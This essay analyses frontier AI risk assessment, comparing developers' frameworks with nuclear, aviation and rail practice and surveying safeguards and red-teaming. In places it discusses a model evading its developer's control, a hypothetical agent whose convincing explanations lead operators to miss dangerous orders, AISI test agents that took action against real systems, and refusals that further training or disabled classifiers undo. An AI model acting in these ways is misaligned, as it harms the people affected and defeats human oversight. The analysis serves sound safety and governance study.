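When assessors disagree, they discuss their reasons and then keep the highest estimate that remains. The report card also shows only the highest risk level for each group of items. Both practices make it harder to average away a serious warning. But ten separate scenarios at level 6 get the same result as one, even though their total risk is higher. Nuclear analysts avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same outcome.

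Wisakanto and colleagues had experts from high-risk industries review the method and released it as a spreadsheet, which was in early testing. They have not shown that separate teams using it would reach similar answers. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the use of established risk and safety methods for frontier AI was still comparatively limited.

### Why a capability score is only an input

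AI developers have much better data on what their models can do than on how much harm those models cause. Touzet and colleagues argue that capability scores should be used as inputs to a risk model rather than as measures of risk. In the cyberattack formula, a score helps estimate the four factors, but the damage also depends on how many people want to attack, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

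A better score can even go with a higher risk. Suppose that the grid agent's developer releases a model that does better on every planning test and proposes eight dangerous orders a year instead of ten. But it explains its orders so convincingly that operators now miss 9 in 10 of the dangerous ones that reach them. The expected number of wide outages is:

8 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.36 a year

The old model's figure was 0.3. The developer's tests would show an improvement, and only the grid company could discover that the risk had gone up.

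### What the Code requires and what developers publish

The European Code of Practice requires more than scores. Under Measure 3.3, a company must model each systemic risk on its list with methods that are at least state of the art. This risk model must build on the scenarios the company wrote under Measure 2.2 and take account of the other information it has gathered, including its test results. Measure 3.4 then requires the company to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a range of figures or a verbal rating such as "moderate", so a company can comply without calculating a number.

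OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework expresses these risks as tiers of capability. In the highest cyber tier, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The tier doesn't include the probability that anyone will use such a model to attack a power grid, or an estimate of how many people the attack would harm.

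OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. This makes it less likely to underestimate a model, but outsiders can't learn from this how likely OpenAI thinks a catastrophe is. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that the risk from misaligned models is "low", which is similarly unclear because different readers could take it to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

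### The dispute over numbers

Critics of quantification say that a probability for an unprecedented event is a guess, and that writing it as a number makes it look like a measurement. The pilot study offers some support for this view, because two groups of specialists interpreted the same test results very differently. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their loss-of-control findings for a similar reason.

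Loss of control is also harder to break into steps than a cyberattack, for which analysts have catalogues of known techniques and many past cases. A model evading its developer's control could choose its next step according to the obstacles it met, and might find a route that nobody had put in the event tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They still think rough bands and written assumptions make an estimate worthwhile. Murray and colleagues are more cautious about entirely new threats, which they say would require a different approach from theirs.

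Kaplan and Garrick answered an early version of this objection. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had argued that the list of possible accidents is endless, so any analysis must leave some out. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that every alternative to nuclear power has the same problem. They suggested adding a row called "other" to the list and asking what probability it should have. Analysts can always use the fact that none of the unlisted accidents has happened yet as evidence.

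Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such a record should change an estimate. Suppose that the grid company had not tested its operators and thought that 0.05 and 0.3 outages a year were equally plausible. The chance of five years without an outage would be 78% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one. After five such years, the company should therefore lower its probability for the higher rate only from 50% to about 22%. Frontier models also have a short record, and it only partly applies to each new model.

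Defenders of numerical estimates also argue that people who avoid numbers still make guesses. A manager who approves the grid agent because "the operator will catch any mistakes" has assumed a miss rate without stating it. If the manager writes down that the operator will miss 1 in 10 mistakes, a colleague can question the figure, and the company can run exercises to test it, which might show that the real rate is 6 in 10. Murray and colleagues publish their estimates partly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

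The defenders are right that estimates should be written down, but writing an estimate down doesn't make it good enough to base a release decision on. A developer can test some of the steps by which a model might escape human control and cause a catastrophe, but it can't check the overall probability within weeks, as the grid company can with its most important number. It would be more honest to publish figures for the steps that can be tested and label the rest as judgement than to multiply everything into a single probability.

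Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events that must not happen. The interlock's rules are requirements of this kind, since they apply however unlikely an accident seems. Engineers can check that the interlock follows its rules, but nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee about the model that writes the orders.

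## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The grid company now expects its agent to cause 0.03 fatal outages a year, or about one every 33 years. Whether that is low enough depends on the acceptance criterion, which the company should have set before it saw the estimate. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and railways often state their criteria as levels of risk, while AI developers mostly use levels of model ability and then judge the remaining risk case by case.

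### Aviation's one in a billion

Under European and American certification guidance, a catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Regulators worked out the figure from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them.

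The limit therefore applies to one failure at a time, and it leaves out pilots' mistakes. Test flights couldn't confirm it, since a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. They have no such rates for software errors, so they don't give those errors a probability and instead develop and check software more strictly the worse an error's effects could be. They must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

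The treatment of software is a closer precedent for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure, but it relies on engineers tracing each requirement into the code, which they can't do with a neural network.

### Risk to one person and risk to everyone

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) gives British nuclear inspectors two figures for the yearly chance that accidents at a site kill any given person, on or off the site. A new plant should at least get below 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, inspectors need not spend time pressing for improvements. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. All these figures guide inspectors' judgement and are not legal limits.

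If the grid company borrows the figure of 1 in 10,000 a year but applies it to fatal outages anywhere in the region, the agent's 0.03 is 300 times the limit. Even the low end of the simulated range, 0.007, is 70 times the limit, so the uncertainty in the estimate doesn't affect the decision. To meet the limit by improving the operator's check alone, the company would have to cut the share of dangerous orders that operators miss, among those that reach them, from 6 in 10 in the exercises to 1 in 500.

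The answer changes if the company measures the risk to one person, as the nuclear inspectors do. Suppose 1,000 people in the region use ventilators at home, they share the risk equally, and each fatal outage kills one of them. Each patient's risk is then 3 in 100,000 a year, which is within the limit. If the region had 200 such patients, each would face a risk of 1.5 in 10,000 a year, which is over the limit, although the expected number of deaths would be the same.

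A limit on individual risk stops a company from exposing a few people to too much danger, but it doesn't cap the total number of deaths when many people share the danger. The nuclear inspectors therefore have a separate target for large accidents. A catastrophe caused by AI could spread a small individual risk over millions of people, so a limit on the risk of the whole event would matter more in that case.

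### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, a company that meets the limit must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means it must take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner's death.

In the grid agent's region with 1,000 ventilator patients, the individual risk is within the limit. The company could add a live check of which lines are in service, so that database errors no longer mislead the operator. In the earlier example, these errors caused five of every nine dangerous orders that got past the interlock. Stopping all of those orders would cut wide outages from 0.3 to about 0.02 a year and prevent about 0.028 deaths a year. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth about £56,000 a year.

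Suppose the check costs £80,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison that counted only deaths would reject it. Under ALARP the company should buy it, because £80,000 is more than the benefit but not grossly more. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, and inspectors expect companies to accept a higher ratio when the possible harm is worse.

Inspectors applying ALARP usually begin by asking whether the company follows good practice in its industry and, if it doesn't, why not. The developer of a frontier model could answer that without any probabilities, even though nobody can say how many deaths a given safeguard would prevent.

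### At least as safe as before

Railway engineers can compare a new system with an existing one instead of using an absolute limit on risk. The European standard EN 50126 describes several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable, including the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. One danger may increase if others fall enough to compensate.

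If the grid company's engineers had caused 0.05 fatal outages a year when they wrote the orders by hand, the agent would pass this test at 0.03, even though that rate is 300 times the illustrative limit. If the engineers had caused 0.02, the agent would fail.

The comparison works well when the old system has a long record and people already accept its risk. It also matters that the new system replaces the old one, because then total risk can't go up and the next system has to meet a standard at least as strict.

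### From a capability threshold to a decision

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set capability thresholds, and each company has its own rules for what happens when a model reaches one. None of the three has published a probability of catastrophe that it would accept.

Google defines a "critical capability level" as one at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds to identify models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

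If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google deems its risk acceptable. If it reaches a level for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, then before releasing the model Google reviews the risk that remains after safeguards. If the level is critical, the review includes a safety case. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what rival models can already do. It must also judge that the model's weights are secure enough against theft, or that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. For levels concerning automated AI research and misalignment, the review also covers high-risk use inside the company.

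This process requires a reason for every decision but sets no fixed standard for that reason. Google describes its assessments as partly subjective and aims for proportionate safeguards, "balancing safety with innovation". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, supports the tracked levels because they prompt action earlier. It also points out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google doesn't explain in practical terms. Google also doesn't name who can block a release.

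Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the two thresholds that replaced this rule. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. Before releasing a model that reaches either threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

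Much then depends on what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the AI safety community, objects that OpenAI sets no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it similarly doesn't say what those levels are. It does promise to write down why it accepted a risk and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

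Anthropic's policy changed the most. Versions before 2026 required a specified set of protections for any model that reached a threshold, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't provide them. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. At this threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and measures against theft of the weights. The industry-wide recommendation is that a developer should make "a strong argument"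 that the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

Anthropic expects to meet both standards for this threshold. The gap is wider for automated research, where the recommendation would probably require security against the best-resourced states. For that threshold, Anthropic commits to do ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development more closely and publish findings. It says it can't guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI would be.

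| Developer | Thresholds | When a model reaches one | Who decides | Role of rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability or usage thresholds | Anthropic follows its own plan and treats the industry-wide standard as an aim | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Rivals' safeguards affect whether Anthropic commits to the higher standard |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before release; for Critical, during development too | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
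| Google | Tracked and critical levels | Safeguards and a review of residual risk; for critical levels, a safety case too | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Google considers rival models when it judges misuse risk and security |

### The Code of Practice and Shanghai's coloured zones

Companies that sign the European Code of Practice must formally decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Commitment 4 requires them to define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they may also use propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

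The company then explains how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. It must add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that understated the model's abilities or safeguards that work less well than expected. It may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company sets the level of acceptable risk itself, so two companies could both follow the Code and accept very different risks.

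A signatory must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A range of dates or a probability distribution is enough. Forecasts are useful because some safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train. If the grid agent's developer expected to reach a new cyber tier within six months, it would need to start improving its security now.

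OpenAI's public framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. The Code lists manipulation among four risks, and allows criteria other than tiers only for risks outside that list. The public framework is a summary, so the full version may include tiers for manipulation.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, connects its thresholds more directly to decisions. It sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model in the green zone, below both lines, is suitable for routine use with monitoring. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Besides what the model can do, the researchers consider where people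 will use it and who might cause harm with it.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires stronger safeguards and allows the model's release once they are good enough, so it is not a red line in this sense.

### The case for capability thresholds

A developer can measure capability before anyone gets hurt and, as the Frontier Model Forum argues, more easily than it can measure risk.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reach a similar conclusion in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), although they consider limits on risk more principled than capability thresholds. Such a limit might cap how much a model raises the probability of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. They advise companies to set limits on risk, use them to choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds, because the probabilities are hard to estimate reliably. This seems sensible, but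 the companies have mostly not set limits on risk, at least in public, so outsiders can't check whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

A threshold can change what a company does, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI reached this conclusion one evening and published it the next day. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity matches the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

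Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. The company released the model later that month, with significantly stronger protections according to its *Safety overview*.

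OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face hack as well as the threshold, and nobody can tell how long it would have paused for the test results alone. Still, the company acted on preliminary results, before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. It might have waited longer under a rule that required a reliable estimate of risk.

### The case against them

Like a test score, a capability threshold leaves out much of what determines risk. The model behind the grid agent might reach none of Google's capability levels. A developer using Google's rule would then deem the model's risk acceptable, even though the grid company's system remained far over the company's own limit. Google's rule covers only the severe risks in its framework, so both results can be true. But the grid company would be wrong to treat the developer's decision as evidence about its own system.

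Leaving out likelihood can also make a threshold too strict. A model might give real help with a weapon that almost nobody has the money or motive to build. A company that looked only at capability would treat that model like one that helped with a common crime. All three companies try to correct for this when they judge the risk that remains after safeguards, but their rules are vaguest at that step.

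It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced this threshold and the one above it with a single threshold close to the higher one.

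Anthropic then revised the new threshold twice in five months. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress in the same year that a chip shortage halved it, the overall pace would stay the same and the second condition would not apply. Anthropic excludes such a case because the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration.

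That is a coherent reason, and a vague threshold is worse than a revised one. But a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it weakens the main advantage of setting one in advance. The temptation to do so is greater when reaching the threshold has expensive consequences. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, one argument for the rewrite is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could require very costly protections or even a pause.

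### Which baseline a company uses

The three companies use two kinds of baseline for marginal risk. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, they tend to compare it with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google's misuse thresholds assume a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

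However, the companies also consider what their competitors do when deciding whether to proceed, and that standard changes over time. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune summarised the clause more starkly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

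Anthropic's policy had a competitor clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, although many people believed it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

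### The argument from collective action

Anthropic justifies the 2026 change by arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly argues that its recommended security levels will do little for society unless the whole field adopts them.

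Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting high risk would get the same reaction. They viewed the change more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept it and used the competitor clause, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They thought it better to be open about the constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour.

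Honesty about a weak commitment has some value, but it doesn't show that proceeding is safer than pausing. Whether it is safer depends on how much Anthropic would lose by pausing, how much its continued presence reduces the danger, and how its rivals would respond. Its policy contains no estimate of any of these. Every developer that believes it is more careful than the others can make the same argument for proceeding. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a short delay is manageable, but it is little evidence of what a year-long pause would do.

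Anthropic has tried to limit how far it can rely on this reasoning. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, so these promises may rarely have any effect.

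Third, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. This resembles the check for good practice that British inspectors make under ALARP, but it is weaker in that Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release while it catches up.

### How absolute risk can creep upward

The main worry about competitor baselines is that many small increases add up. If grid companies judge each new agent against the most dangerous one already in use, and accept up to 10% more risk as negligible, then after ten such decisions the rate of fatal outages could rise from 0.03 to 0.078 a year, even though each company could truthfully say it had added very little. A fixed limit would prevent this, and so would the railway principle, which allows no overall increase.

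Whether a model adds less risk because a rival's is already available depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal can already rent an equally capable model with no safeguards, a second one adds little risk, although it gives the criminal an alternative if the first developer tightens its rules. But each deployment adds its own risk of accidents. If a second grid company adopts an agent as dangerous as its neighbour's, the expected number of fatal outages across the two regions doubles from 0.03 to 0.06.

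Google's rules partly reflect this difference. Google considers rival models when it judges whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, but not when it judges its safeguards against misalignment. It allows the comparison for both misuse and misalignment when deciding how to protect model weights. Making the comparison there is harder to justify for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, since each theft could give another group the means to build something more dangerous.

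Anthropic deals with the worry mainly through disclosure. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve the Risk Report. These rules make it harder to hide an increase in absolute risk, but they don't set a level at which the company must stop.

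A nuclear operator could not justify exceeding the tolerability limit by pointing to a worse plant nearby, because the same inspectors judge both. AI developers have no such inspectors. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic believes this, it should be pushing harder for regulation than it has been.

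## Choosing controls and testing whether they work

The grid company expects its agent to cause 0.3 wide outages a year, including 0.03 fatal ones, so it needs stronger controls. It could take away some of the agent's authority, add a second interlock or give its operators more training. Safety engineers rank such measures in a standard order of preference.

### The order of preference

Guide 51 tells designers to first remove or reduce a hazard through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices if some risk remains. Warnings and instructions come last, so a company should rely on procedures and people only for the risks that design and protective devices can't control.

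The order assumes that some controls last longer than others. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a design feature is likely to keep working, whereas a guard can fail and people may ignore instructions.

Suppose that only orders for the main high-voltage lines can black out a region. The company could build the system so that the agent can submit orders only for local lines. Then neither a mistake by the agent nor false data from an intruder could make it cause a wide outage. A second interlock, which is a barrier, would come next in the order of preference, and training would come last. Operators missed 6 in 10 dangerous orders in the exercises, which shows how little protection a human check can give.

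Limiting the agent introduces a new risk, because engineers would have to write the main-line orders by hand, and they make mistakes too. If their orders caused 0.05 fatal outages a year, the company would face more risk than before, even though it had removed the agent's hazard.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to choose controls for its own work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test, and some of them took action against real people and systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, which removed the hazard but also meant that it learned nothing from them. Before resuming, it placed tighter limits on internet access, which act as a barrier, and added live monitoring, which works only if someone reacts in time. It also reconsidered how it designs the tests.

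### The controls available for AI models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) is the closest thing to a shared catalogue of AI controls. The table below sorts its main entries by the safety engineers' order and adds two measures the catalogue doesn't cover, security for model weights and not releasing the model.

| Control | Step | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Not releasing the model | Remove the hazard | Staff may still use it, and someone may steal it |
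| Filtering training data | Remove the hazard | Useful knowledge goes too, and others may restore the ability |
| Restricting the model's tools and permissions | Remove the hazard, or barrier | The model can do less useful work |
| Training the model to refuse | Barrier | The model keeps the dangerous ability |
| Input and output classifiers | Barrier | They miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones |
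| Security for model weights | Barrier | The most capable states may still get in |
| User verification and tiered access | Procedure | A trusted user may misuse the access or lose control of it |
| Usage monitoring | Procedure | Staff may act too late |
| Staged release | Procedure | Rare failures may not appear in the early stages |

Refusal training is closer to a removable guard than to a control from the first step, even though it changes the model itself. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a small amount of further training can undo the refusals.

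The Forum also says that developers currently rely more on controls they apply after training, because they can implement and test these more reliably. AI developers therefore put most of their effort into the lower steps. This is partly justified, because the knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine can also help it modify a pathogen, and removing all of it would make the model far less useful for medicine.

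### Removing dangerous knowledge

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

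| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the attack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The removal probably had a limited effect because skill at ordinary programming carries over to hacking.

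Moonshot said it made the cuts to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It succeeded on this test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it. But this comparison measures marginal risk against a rival's model, and the absolute level of hacking ability that anyone can download still went up.

Filtering matters most for open models because the developer can't recall them or control how people run them. Refusals may not help much. In a joint British and American assessment of the earlier Kimi K3, published by NIST, the US standards agency, the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits.

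It is less clear how long the effect of filtering lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, especially those that infect humans, but remained about as good at other tasks. Filtering worked better in larger models. However, further training restored the lost performance with about $80 of computing, even for the largest model.

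That model had 3 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. Restoring a lost ability would probably cost much more in a model that large, but the protein results don't show how much more. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that filtering often takes much more computing to undo than safeguards added after training, and that some developers have cited filtering as a reason to publish weights. The $80 figure is a good reason to demand evidence that filtering is hard to undo before accepting that argument.

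Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which they call unlearning. Ziosi and colleagues report that existing methods suppress dangerous abilities in most situations, but that determined users can easily restore those abilities.

### Classifiers, access and monitoring

The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds of classifier, which can check both users' requests and a model's answers. A developer can instruct a general language model to flag harmful text, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. A model trained for this task is cheaper to run and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it. A "probe" is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. It adds almost no delay but generally needs retraining for each new model.

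Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 in 200 of the rest will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 50,000 innocent ones. Reviewers would have to read about 530 flagged conversations, on average, to find one malicious one. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more attacks.

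User verification is a partial solution because it lets a developer loosen safeguards for people it has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for a biology model. Restricting access to a tool works less well if outsiders can build their own copy. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can do this, developed with SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an unreleased version of OpenAI's model without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the tasks, and beat the published tools' results in some cases.

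Monitoring can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation, but a warning reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Usual responses include suspending an account or, in severe cases, telling the police. Storing conversations for later review also means keeping private information about many innocent users.

Staged release limits the damage while a developer learns how people use a model. The early stages are good at revealing common problems but can miss rare ones. If the grid company let its agent write a tenth of the orders for three months, it would expect 0.25 dangerous orders and have a 78% chance of seeing none.

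### Security for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's classifiers, user verification and monitoring, because these run on the developer's computers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to |
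|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in routine operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

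Nuclear security uses a similar approach. The NRC specifies an attacking force that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly probability of an attack. A developer that claims to meet SL3 likewise states which attackers it prepared for, but not how likely a theft is.

### How much another layer helps

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that a single failure doesn't lead to harm. Suppose the grid company adds a second interlock that misses 1 dangerous order in 50. If its misses are independent of the existing checks, the expected number of wide outages becomes:

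0.3 × 1/50 = 0.006 a year

That is one outage every 167 years. But suppose that, in a tenth of the cases that now lead to an outage, whatever defeats the existing checks also defeats the new interlock. All of them might rely on a network diagram that omits a new connection, for example. The result is then:

0.3 × (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/50) ≈ 0.035 a year

This is about six times the first figure, and 0.03 of it comes from the shared cause. Even with a much better interlock that missed only 1 in 500 for other reasons, the total would still be about 0.031. Reliability engineers call failures of this kind common-cause failures, and they call the shared fraction the beta factor. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled almost all of the emergency generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

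A tenth is also optimistic if the new interlock uses the same information as the old checks. Errors in the outage database caused about 93% of the outages in the earlier estimate. A second interlock that used the same database would miss all of these, so the company would still expect about 0.28 outages a year. The company should therefore make sure that the new interlock uses live measurements before trying to reduce its miss rate.

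The company would expect 0.0006 fatal outages a year in the independent case and 0.0035 with the shared cause. These are 6 and 35 times its illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 for any fatal outage in the region. If it keeps that limit, it would probably have to take control of the main lines away from the agent.

AI safeguards can share weaknesses too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a classifier may be another copy of the model it checks, in which case both may fail on the same requests. A developer can measure the overlap by testing the second safeguard only on harmful requests that got past the first, as the grid company did when it tested its operators on the orders the interlock had missed.

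### Testing the layers

In red-teaming, specialists try to defeat a safeguard so that the developer can fix its weaknesses. A developer's own staff know the system well but may overlook the same weaknesses as its designers, so companies also hire outside specialists. In a bug bounty, the company pays outsiders for each weakness they report. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so the tests are less likely to underestimate what an attacker could do.

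A test of the whole product can miss a failure in one of its safeguards. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the production safeguards on, the refusal rate was 100% because none of the model's answers got through. With the biological classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October 2026, and a week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% even without the classifiers. The model's own refusals matter because classifiers can fail and a developer may switch them off for trusted users.

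How much a perfect score shows depends on the number of tests. If the grid company tested its second interlock on 149 dangerous orders and it caught them all, the company could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1 in 50. The company would need about 3,000 orders without a miss to show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. Both figures assume that the test orders resemble the real ones, and the company can't assume this if an attacker is looking for orders that the interlock misses.

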